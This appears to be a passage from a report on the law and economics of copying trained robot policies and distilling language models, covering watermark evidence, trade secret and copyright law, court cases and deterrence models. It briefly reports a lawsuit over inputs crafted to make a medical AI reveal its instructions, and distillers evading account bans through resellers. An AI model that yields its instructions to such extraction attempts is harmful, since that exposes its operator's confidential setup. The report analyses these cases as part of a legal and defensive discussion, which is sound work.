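Registration also settles most disputes about who copied whom. A thief can add a new watermark to a stolen policy and accuse the owner, but the thief's watermark won't be in the owner's earlier, registered version. The registration date doesn't prove that the registrant trained the policy, though, because a thief could steal an unreleased policy and register it first. Owners should therefore register early versions as well as finished ones.

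### What a neutral examiner would do

Someone other than the owner should run the test, because an owner who wants a match can choose the recordings that give one. The suspect may substitute a different policy for the test, so the examiner should take the software from a machine in ordinary use or buy the product anonymously. CoNoCo's camera test helps here because the suspect doesn't know when it happens.

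Next, the examiner should test some policies that are certainly not copies. The masks that Tekgul and Asokan forged for the Pong policy also matched other policies trained with the same algorithm, so an examiner who trained a few of these could have rejected the claim. Training policies for comparison costs little for a video game, but for a walking robot each one could require a simulator, a reward function and months of work, and the court would have to decide who pays.

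If two companies adapt the same public robot model, their policies may share quirks that neither copied from the other. The FLARE experiments offer no evidence on this, because their policies were not derived from a common model. The examiner would need to test the public model itself and other adaptations of it for the same quirks. An owner can avoid the problem by adding a watermark to its own adapted version.

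The test also exposes some of the owner's secrets. Once the suspect's experts know the masks or the secret states, other thieves may learn how to remove the marks. An examiner can keep these details confidential, but the accused company has a strong interest in checking the method used against it. The owner can prepare several independent marks and reveal only one in each dispute.

### What a court would still need

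In a typical American civil case, the owner has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A match from a market search with a 0.1% false-positive rate would, alone, barely reach the civil standard. When American federal judges decide whether to admit an expert's method, they also consider whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. Researchers have tested most of these methods only on a few games or simulated robots and don't yet know the error rate on commercial products.

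Liu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on their watermark in legal settings. They describe its guarantees as empirical, and they assume in their tests that the suspect still runs the owner's sealed software.

Even a certain match does not show how the suspect got the policy. They may have a licence, or may have bought it in good faith. A watermark that survives extraction would also not show whether the copier broke into a server or recorded a robot they had bought, a difference that matters a great deal in law. To establish what happened, the owner needs ordinary evidence such as server logs, sales records, emails and the testimony of former employees.

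A match may be most useful for persuading a court to order the suspect to disclose the weights and training records. A company that trained its own policy should have a simulator, a reward function, failed runs and a series of earlier versions, and can show them to the examiner in confidence. A company that took the weights will have trouble producing convincing records of how it trained them. One that extracted the policy may have real training records, but the data will consist of states paired with the original's actions, and the company will have to explain where it got them.

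## What the law treats as theft

In American and European law, a copier's liability usually depends more on how they got access to the policy than on how closely the copy resembles it. Taking someone else's file of weights can break several laws, but training a network on the behaviour of a machine one owns probably breaks none, unless the buyer has promised not to. A company accused of copying may therefore have a good defence if it recorded robots that it had bought.

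### Trade secrets and stolen weights

In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue. Under both, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. To win a civil case, the owner must also prove misappropriation. This usually means that someone either acquired the secret when they knew, or had reason to know, that it came through improper means, or used or disclosed it without permission. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent development.

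Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, concludes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026) that the weights of leading language models "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret. A robot policy should satisfy it too if the owner has restricted access to the file. An owner who sends the weights to contractors without a confidentiality agreement may lose the protection. If the policy is an adapted version of a public model, only the adaptation is secret. A court might also consider the weights readily ascertainable, and so not a trade secret, if any buyer of the robot can download them through a cable. Encrypting the weights, even imperfectly, therefore helps the owner in court.

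An owner who wins can recover their loss, plus any of the copier's gains not already counted in that loss. If the copier acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The owner doesn't have to prove that the copier used the policy, because acquiring it improperly is enough.

Prosecutors have to prove more about the thief's intentions.

| Offence | What the thief must have intended or known | Maximum for a person, per count | Maximum fine for a company, per count |
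| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of trade secrets | Intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer | 10 years and $250,000 | $5 million, or three times the secret's value to the company if that is more |
| Economic espionage | Intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years and $5 million | $10 million, or three times the secret's value to the company if that is more |

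The value of the secret includes the development costs that the company avoided. For the policy in the earlier example, which cost $20 million to develop, the maximum fine could be $60 million.

The US Economic Espionage Act did not always cover policies that a company uses only in-house. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer, copied code from Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system in 2009, and a jury convicted him. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2012 because the act then covered only products made for or placed in commerce, and Goldman did not intend to sell or license the system. Congress amended the act the same year to also cover secrets that relate to a product or service used in commerce, so it should now protect a trading policy that its owner uses only in-house.

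The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar definition. It also lets courts stop the sale of goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, which could include a robot running a stolen policy. It covers only civil cases and leaves criminal penalties to the member states.

### Working back from the product

The leading American case on reverse engineering is Kewanee v. Bicron, which the Supreme Court decided in 1974. Kewanee had spent more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for radiation detectors. Some of its employees left to form or join Bicron, which grew such a crystal within nine months. The Court ruled for Kewanee, but said trade secret law does not protect against reverse engineering, meaning "starting with the known product and working backward to divine the process" behind it. If Bicron had bought a crystal and worked out the method from it, Kewanee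 would have had no claim.

The EU directive similarly lets people observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to.

Recording a robot one has bought easily fits both rules. A buyer might even be free to open the robot and read the weights from its memory, since that is a form of disassembly. Trade secret law may therefore allow some direct copying as well as most extraction, although contract and copyright law may still forbid it.

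Hosted models are harder to classify because the customer never possesses the product. Tishler relays the argument that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner has released only through controlled access. On that view, someone who extracts it takes what the owner chose not to sell. One difficulty is that extraction doesn't recover the weights, so the owner has to claim the model's behaviour as the secret, and customers see that behaviour every day. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, notes that no court has treated outputs as a proxy for the secrets behind them.

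The best precedent for owners is Compulife v. Newman. Compulife ran a website where anyone could get life insurance quotes, and a competitor's bot collected more than 43 million of them in four days. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because Compulife had allowed the public to take only as many quotes as "humanly possible". The same court ruled for Compulife again in 2024.

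Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. But the quotes were part of Compulife's secret database, so someone with enough of them has much of the database, whereas a model's answers are not part of its weights. The precedent is even less useful to a robot maker, because a customer who records every motor command collects only what the machines normally produce.

### Copyright in weights and actions

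American copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office doesn't register material that an AI system generated by itself, and a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025). The text that a distiller copies therefore usually has no copyright.

Copyright is unlikely to protect a robot's movements. In 2015 an appeals court refused to protect a sequence of yoga poses because the sequence was a system for improving health, and copyright doesn't cover systems. A robot's way of lifting a box is at least as practical, so the same reasoning would probably apply.

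Variant thinks the weights probably have no copyright either, because a training process set them and because they work like machinery and express nothing to a reader. Variant invests in technology that benefits if distillation is lawful, but it also cites the best counterargument, from the legal scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo. They think that someone who programs and trains a machine may be involved enough to count as the author of its output. A designer who spent months adjusting a reward function might make that argument about a policy, though it would help mainly against direct copying.

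Copyright does cover human-written code, including the simulator and the program that runs the policy. A thief who takes that program along with the weights infringes copyright, but could avoid infringing by taking only the weights and writing a new program.

American copyright law also forbids breaking digital locks on protected works. If a robot maker encrypts its control program and weights together, a buyer who breaks the encryption to get the weights may violate this rule, because the program is a protected work. The rule may not apply if the encrypted file contains only weights, so the maker has a legal as well as a technical reason to encrypt them together.

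Patents are another option, but an appeals court ruled in Recentive v. Fox (2025) that merely applying ordinary machine learning to a new field is not patentable.

### Promises not to train a rival

A contract can forbid what trade secret and copyright law allow. Anthropic's terms prohibit using its services to train competing models. They also prohibit giving false account details and trying to get around its safeguards. Most American courts have enforced bans on reverse engineering in software contracts, although one appeals court refused to enforce such a ban in 1988.

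Bans on training are easier to challenge than rules about access. In X v. Bright Data, the social network X sued a company that collected and sold posts by X's users. The court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data, but in 2024 it dismissed the contract claim because federal copyright law overrode it. X did not own the posts, and the judge thought that giving it an owner's control over them by contract would let it "entrench its own private copyright system". X had also shown no harm from the access itself. Variant points out that Anthropic is in a similar position, because it gives away the rights in its outputs and then tries to control how customers use them.

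When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping, Anthropic took the opposite side, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. A federal court disagreed in March 2026 and returned the case to state court. Anthropic can still defend its own terms, but an opponent will quote its earlier argument.

A robot maker may have an easier time enforcing its contracts. The court in X v. Bright Data objected to standard terms offered to the whole world, and said that negotiated contracts between companies raise less concern. A warehouse operator that buys 100 robots normally negotiates its contract. Motor commands are also further from the writings and images that copyright law governs, so copyright law is less likely to override a contract about them.

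A contract's main weakness is that it binds only the people who agreed to it. A distiller can buy Claude's answers from a reseller, and a robot company can buy a competitor's machine second-hand. The owner also has to prove a loss. Ordinary contract law doesn't allow the extra damages available for wilful theft of a trade secret, and many commercial contracts limit liability to a fixed sum.

### Unauthorised access

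The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer misuse, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden.

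An employee who is allowed to open the weights file for work therefore probably doesn't violate the act by copying it for a competitor. The same is probably true of a customer who uses a valid account to collect training data. The Court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of a person's access or whether a technical barrier is required.

Returning after a ban is legally riskier. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), an appeals court found that Power violated the act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook demanded in writing that it stop. Variant thinks the same argument is solid against a distiller who keeps opening fake accounts after Anthropic has clearly revoked access. To sue under the act, the owner normally needs at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating and strengthening the system, while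 others require harm to the system itself. The value of the copied answers may not count.

None of this helps against someone who films a robot in the street, because filming accesses no computer.

### Thefts that reached court

The biggest recent AI case concerned Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who uploaded confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while setting up a company in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer's argument that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them".

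In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge set aside the espionage convictions but kept those for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

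Ding could have received up to ten years on each remaining count. The judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months, with two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That article gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

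The case shows that prosecutors can win without proving that a thief's company used the files. It doesn't establish how a court would treat a policy, because the files were documents about chips and data centres, not trained weights. It also doesn't cover extraction, since Ding copied the documents directly.

Waymo v. Uber was closer to robotics. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving Google's self-driving project in January 2016, and founded a company that Uber bought that August. Waymo sued Uber in 2017. The dispute at trial was mostly about lidar, the laser sensors that measure distances around a car, not the driving policy. The companies settled a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information.

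Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one file, which tracked the project's goals, progress and technical problems. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in August 2020, but President Trump pardoned him the following January before he had served any of it. The plea is encouraging for policy owners, because if a progress report can be a trade secret, so can records of failed training runs and difficult test cases. Because Uber settled, no court decided how much it would have owed if it had put a stolen policy in its cars.

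The trading strategy at issue in Jane Street v. Millennium was much more like a policy, because it turned market conditions into orders as a policy turns states into actions. Jane Street, a trading firm, sued the hedge fund Millennium and two former Jane Street traders in April 2024 over the strategy, which had earned Jane Street about $1 billion the year before. The traders replied that they were using their general skill and experience. The parties settled that December on undisclosed terms, so the court never decided how to distinguish a trader's skill from the firm's secrets.

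Jane Street also lost some secrecy by suing, because its lawyers accidentally revealed at a hearing that the strategy traded options in India. The Indian securities regulator began looking into the firm's trading there after press reports about the lawsuit, and in 2025 accused it of market manipulation, which Jane Street denies.

Companies that hire suspected thieves can be hard to sue. In June 2026 a judge permanently dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to get its secrets. She reasoned that asking new employees about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Even if the case had continued, xAI would have had to connect a stolen file to something inside OpenAI's models, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* considers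 perhaps the harder problem. Stolen weights would be easier to recognise in a rival's model than the contents of a stolen file.

The closest decision on trained weights may be a 2025 ruling by the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. The court ruled for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, against the maker of a rival camera app. Both apps had a filter that turned people into cartoon characters, and the models behind the filters had very similar structures and weights. The court treated the copying as unfair competition. The case did not involve a reinforcement learning policy, but the reasoning should apply to a policy that someone copied directly.

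### Distillation in the courts and in Congress

No lawsuit or prosecution over the distillation of a commercial language model seems to have become public by early December 2026. In May, Tishler knew of no published decision that directly addressed the question.

OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, came closest. In February 2025 it sued its competitor Pathway, alleging that Pathway had posed as a medical provider and sent inputs designed to make the system reveal its instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to continue the claims in its existing suit against Doximity. OpenEvidence also settled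 with a third company, Veracity Health.

A ruling for OpenEvidence would only partly help developers. Someone who copies an agent's written instructions can extract them word for word and so obtain the alleged secret itself, but someone who distils a model does not. The ruling could still clarify whether using a false identity makes ordinary queries an improper means of obtaining a secret, which matters a great deal for the campaigns Anthropic has described.

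A distiller could also deny having trained on the answers. Tishler imagines a company that says it collected them only to check its own model, which is a normal practice. The developer could not disprove that claim from its logs alone.

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would order an assessment of foreign extraction attacks on American closed-source models, create a public list of the attackers, and authorise sanctions and trade restrictions against them. A House committee approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation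 in the AI Race*.

The government would impose these penalties, and a developer could not use them to claim damages. They also target foreign attackers, so they would not affect an American warehouse that copies an American robot. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers existing trade secret and computer misuse laws probably inadequate against large state-backed campaigns, but it wants the bill changed to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

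A second bill, which is bipartisan and gentler, would have the federal standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

An American state acting alone would have difficulty creating a right against imitation. Florida once made it illegal to copy a boat hull by taking a mould from a finished boat. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft (1989) because it interfered with the federal patent system's balance between protection and free copying. Congress later protected hull designs. A law against training on a robot's visible behaviour would resemble Florida's, so it would probably have to come from Congress too.

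### One policy copied twice

Suppose an American company sells warehouse robots. It encrypts the weights of the policy that controls them, and only a few engineers can open the original file. One engineer copies the file and the program that runs it, joins a competitor, and tells the new employer where both came from. The competitor installs them in its own robots.

Suppose instead that a customer buys 100 of the robots under its own name. It records their sensor readings and motor commands for six months, trains a new policy on the recordings, and starts selling robots that use it. The table is based on American law.

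| Claim | The engineer takes the files | The customer records the robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secrets, civil | Would probably succeed against the engineer and the competitor | Would probably fail, unless the customer had agreed to keep the recorded data secret |
| Trade secrets, criminal | A conviction is realistic | A conviction is very unlikely |
| Copyright | Would probably succeed for the program and fail for the weights | Would probably fail |
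| Contract | Would probably succeed against the engineer, who signed a confidentiality agreement, but not against the competitor | Would probably succeed if the contract forbids training a rival policy, and otherwise fail |
| Computer misuse | Would probably fail, because the engineer was allowed to open the file | Would fail |

The amounts at stake also differ. A copy of the 36-month policy from the earlier example costs its owner $24 million. A court could award up to $72 million for a wilful and malicious theft, but for breaking the contract the customer would owe at most about $24 million, and less if the contract limits liability.

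Small changes to the facts can reverse some of these results. If the engineer had used a colleague's password to open the file without permission, the computer misuse claim would become strong. If the customer had bought the robots under a false name because the maker refuses to sell to competitors, the maker could argue that the misrepresentation made the whole exercise improper.

The maker's claims also depend on the wording of the customer's contract. A ban on training a competing policy gives the maker a contract claim. A promise to keep the motor commands confidential may also give it a trade secret claim, because breaking a duty of secrecy is an improper means of getting information. That promise could cover data from inside the robot, but it is unlikely to cover movements that any visitor to the warehouse can see.

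If the customer only sells the recordings to another manufacturer, which then trains the policy, the maker can sue the customer for breaking a ban on such sales. The maker would have little chance against the other manufacturer, which never agreed to the ban, unless it could show that the manufacturer knew about the ban and persuaded the customer to break it.

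## Whether the threat of punishment deters copying

A customer who can lawfully train a rival policy on recordings of its robots has no punishment to fear. An engineer who takes the weights risks prison and a lawsuit. The owner hopes these risks will deter most engineers, and economists have a simple way to work out when they should.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off than if they spent their time and money on something else. On this view, criminals need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, copying pays when

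G > p × F

where G is the net gain from copying, p is the probability of punishment and F is the penalty. Suppose a copier stands to gain $10 million. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make copying unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough.

This is the main argument that watermarks can deter theft even though they do not block copying. An owner who can raise p gains a lot, because a court is much more likely to impose $20 million than $200 million. Tekgul and Asokan also describe ownership checks as a defence "by deterrence".

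But a watermark alone can hardly raise p from 5% to 50%, because the owner needs more than proof. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of noticing the copy, an 80% chance of then finding out who made it, a 50% chance of proving that it is a copy, and a 25% chance of getting a court to enforce a penalty. Multiplying these gives a p of 5%. A perfect watermark would raise the chance of proof to 100%, but this would only double p to 10%, and the necessary penalty would still be $100 million.

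The warehouse robots are a more hopeful example for owners. A competitor that received the 36-month policy's files for almost nothing would gain about $6 million, and a court could award up to $72 million against it, so a chance of punishment above about 8% should deter it. A customer who recorded the robots in breach of contract would gain $4 million and owe at most about $24 million, so the chance of punishment would have to be about 17% to deter the customer.

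These figures are for a thief who knows about the risk. An owner can announce that a policy carries a watermark and keep the key secret, although the announcement may also prompt a thief to look for ways to remove the watermark. Tekgul and Asokan assume a thief who suspects that some check exists but doesn't know how it works. They tested whether their fingerprint identifies copies but didn't test whether it deters theft.

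A fine also deters a thief only up to the amount the thief can pay. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's model seems to imply that fines should be enormous and imposed rarely. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of later work, explain that this often fails because a fine cannot take more than the offender has, and because very large fines impose a lot of risk on people who dislike it. If a start-up has only $15 million to lose, a $200 million penalty is no worse for it than a $15 million one, and deterring it from a $10 million gain would take a 67% chance of punishment.

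Delay weakens the threat too. A judge sentenced Linwei Ding in 2026 for copying files from Google in 2022 and 2023. A start-up that discounts the future by 20% a year treats a $20 million penalty four years away as equivalent to one of less than $10 million today.

For an act that does harm h and is punished with probability p, Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine of h / p, so that people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. This is hard to apply to copying because h is disputed, and courts and legislators have to decide what counts as harm. A copy of the 36-month policy costs its owner $24 million, but customers save $18 million of that. A fine based on the owner's whole loss ignores the customers' savings, while one based on the remaining $6 million may be too small to keep owners investing.

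### Likely punishment or severe punishment

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance mattered more, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. Polinsky and Shavell suggest some reasons why this might be true of prison. The first years may be the worst, partly because of the stigma of having been in prison at all, and people who discount the future care less about later years.

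Later research mostly supports the judicial view. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more reliably than long sentences do. Much of this evidence concerns policing and street crime. A robotics company has lawyers and time to deliberate, so it may pay more attention to the size of a penalty than a burglar does. It would also have trouble estimating p, because courts have decided so few cases about trained policies.

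Evidence on companies gives less support for relying on penalties alone. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime in *What Works?* (2016) and found that single measures, such as new laws or punishments, did not consistently reduce offending, while combinations of measures did. A policy owner might therefore do better to combine access controls, staff training, inspections and a credible threat of a lawsuit than to rely on any one of them. But the research covers corporate offences in general, not the theft of software or trade secrets.

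Music piracy is a closer parallel to cheap digital copying. In 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to find out who was sharing files. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang, in *Piracy and Music Sales*, estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. The effects then almost vanished, probably because enforcement was weak. Watermarks could lose their deterrent effect in the same way if owners announce them but never take anyone to court. But companies that copy policies have much more at stake than people who download songs, and may react differently.

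Studies that measure whether trade-secret prosecutions prevent later thefts are hard to find. Researchers can't easily count thefts that owners don't notice or don't disclose, and the studies of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act measured research spending and patents rather than thefts.

A developer of language models could get some direct evidence about deterrence from an inexpensive experiment. It could warn a random half of its suspicious accounts that it can trace models trained on its answers, then see whether those accounts send fewer queries than the rest. The developer would have to check that the distillers hadn't moved to new accounts, because that would also reduce queries from the warned accounts.

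### Six kinds of copier

The model suits some copiers much better than others.

| Copier | Can the owner identify them? | Can they pay? | Can a court reach them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Usually, if the owner logs access to the weights | Rarely in full, but they can go to prison | Yes, unless they leave the country |
| Domestic rival | Often, once it sells a product | Usually | Yes |
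| Customer | Usually for robots; less often for hosted services, where accounts may be false | Often, but the contract may limit the amount | Usually, if the customer is in the same country |
| Anonymous seller | Rarely | Unknown | Only after someone identifies them |
| Foreign company | Often, once it sells a product | Usually | Only through property or business in countries that cooperate |
| State-backed group | Sometimes, with help from intelligence agencies | Money matters little | Hardly ever |

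An established domestic rival fits the deterrence model best. It has assets, sells its products openly, and has investors and customers who would dislike a lawsuit. A watermark can be valuable here because the owner may suspect copying but be unable to prove it. A start-up with little to lose is harder to deter, unless its founders fear for their careers.

An employee has less money but risks prison and may never work in the industry again. Server logs are usually more useful than a watermark for catching one, since they can show who opened the file, but they deter employees only if employees believe someone reads them. Ding's sentence of just under a year may not frighten other engineers much, although losing a career at Google is also a heavy penalty.

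The threat of punishment may change how a customer copies a policy without making copying less common. Polinsky and Shavell use the term marginal deterrence for penalties that rise with the harm, so that someone who will offend anyway chooses the less harmful offence. American law does something like this for robots. Taking the weights from the maker's server is a crime, while recording a robot after buying it is usually lawful or at worst a breach of contract. A company that wants a copy therefore has a good reason to buy the robot and record it. If the law punished both equally, the company might as well steal the weights, which give a perfect copy.

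Anonymous sellers have little to fear, because a watermark can prove that a file is a copy without revealing who uploaded it. Liu and colleagues' method gives each licensee a different key, so the owner can identify the licensee whose copy leaked. This gives licensees a reason to guard the policy, even if a court never finds the seller. The owner can also sue businesses that knowingly use the stolen file. Polinsky and Shavell point out that private lawsuits work when victims know who harmed them, and that society may otherwise need public investigators, so an owner who can't identify the copier probably needs the police.

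A foreign company can ignore an American judgment if it has no property or customers in America. Suppose it expects to earn $10 million from a copy, $8 million at home and $2 million in America. An American ban on the product would cost it only the $2 million. The threat is much stronger if a ban would also cover the company's other products, or if the company hopes to raise money from American investors. A Chinese maker of warehouse robots that sells mostly in Europe and America may be easier to deter than an AI company that sells mostly in China.

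State-backed groups fit the model worst. A government may want a policy for its military and may protect the people who steal it, so neither the gain nor the penalty is mainly about money. Criminal charges can still make it risky for the thieves to travel. The NSA, CISA and FBI suspect that the Chinese government knew about the distillation campaigns, but that would not mean it directed them. A private company whose government only tolerates its copying may still care about foreign customers.

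### Penalties without a trial

A developer can close an account as soon as it suspects distillation, without proving anything in court. Whether this deters the distiller depends on what a new account costs and how much it yields before the developer closes it. Suppose a false account costs $50 to set up. If it yields answers worth $500 before it is closed, the distiller will keep opening accounts even if the developer catches every one. If it yields only $30 worth, the distiller loses money on each account. Closing accounts quickly can therefore deter copying even when there is no other penalty.

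Resellers make it harder to identify who is copying a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations" that pass on queries and make them difficult to trace. The agencies say Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and had software that switched to another route when the model's owner blocked one.

The agencies recommend three immediate actions to American AI companies, none of which requires a court: detect and block suspicious use, share information about it with one another, and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Altered answers reduce the distiller's gain, and a distiller who can't tell which answers are altered has to spend money checking them. But a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would also receive worse answers and might not know it.

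A robot maker can refuse software updates or repairs to a customer who trains a rival policy, if the contract and competition law allow it. This could be a more serious threat than a lawsuit to a warehouse that depends on 100 of the maker's robots.

Polinsky and Shavell distinguish penalties for a dangerous act from penalties for the harm it causes. Penalties for the act can be lower, and the act is sometimes easier to observe. For distillation, the act could be opening accounts under false names. Penalising that act would avoid the hardest part of the case, which is proving that a finished model depends on the answers obtained through those accounts. Sokhansanj's proposals take this approach.

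Tighter defences seem to have slowed at least one company. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. This is evidence for prevention more than for deterrence, because Z.AI apparently still wanted the data but had trouble getting it. The company did release another model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

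Governments can also impose sanctions or withhold export licences without convicting anyone. Representative Huizenga's bill on distillation would authorise sanctions against foreign copiers, but it has not become law. An American rule on the remote use of advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026, affects some of the same companies. Chinese AI companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them. American export controls had not forbidden this, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

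The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

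The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, and did not give distillation as a reason. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also praised it for closing loopholes in export controls (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule even removed the export-control category for AI model weights, though the government had already said in 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation that created that category.

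The rule is a poor deterrent to copying because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they copy. In the formula, F should include only what a company loses by copying and would otherwise keep, so it should exclude access to chips that the company loses either way. Losing that access may even make copying more attractive, since a company with less computing power has more to gain from the answers of someone else's model, as long as it has enough to train on them. A Chinese company might still see the rule as part of one campaign. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American AI companies as clamping down together on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

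Export policy also changes for reasons unrelated to copying. In January 2026 the American government's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. Licence applications for Nvidia's H200 chips, previously presumed to be refused, would now be reviewed case by case. To deter copying with export controls, a government would have to tell companies which conduct would lose them access to chips and how they could regain it.

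### Honest developers, uneven enforcement and retaliation

Punishment can also discourage people who have copied nothing. Polinsky and Shavell include wrongful verdicts in the model. Let p now be the chance that a developer ends up in court, a the chance that the court wrongly clears a copier, and c the chance that it wrongly finds against an honest developer. Copying then pays when

G > p × (1 − a − c) × F

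Courts weaken deterrence both when they clear copiers and when they penalise honest developers, because both mistakes narrow the gap between the penalties the two groups can expect. Suppose a copier gains $10 million and has a 50% chance of being taken to court, and that courts wrongly clear 20% of the copiers they try and wrongly penalise 4% of the honest developers. A penalty of $20 million would be enough to deter the copier if courts made no mistakes, but with these error rates it has to be about $26 million. An honest developer who is equally likely to end up in court then faces an expected penalty of about $500,000. Honest developers should reach court less often in practice, but even a small risk could put off a university laboratory.

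People also take excessive precautions when they fear a mistaken verdict. A small robotics company might avoid testing a competitor's product, or stop using a commercial language model for work the contract allows. Much of the public evidence on extraction comes from researchers who copied policies to see whether they could. A law against any unauthorised copying might have required Zhuang and colleagues to get permission before testing policies others had put online. An exemption for research would help, though companies could then describe commercial copying as research.

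Another objection is that enforcement is uneven. The September advisory names only Chinese companies, although Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's technology. The agencies may have good reasons to treat the cases differently, such as the use of false accounts. But the threat won't deter American companies if they expect no punishment, or Chinese companies if they expect sanctions whatever they do. Owners also differ in their ability to enforce their rights. A start-up with a good shirt-folding policy may be unable to afford a lawsuit that Waymo could easily pay for, so a copier who understands this will choose to copy from the start-up.

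Governments can also retaliate against sanctions. China has vowed countermeasures over the distillation accusations, and a 2021 law allows it to act against people and organisations that help to impose foreign sanctions. Retaliation may hurt companies outside the dispute. Anthropic has few sales in China to lose, but an American chip maker or aircraft manufacturer may have many. Those exporters have a strong reason to lobby against sanctions. If Chinese AI companies expect the lobbying to succeed, the threat of sanctions will do little to deter them.
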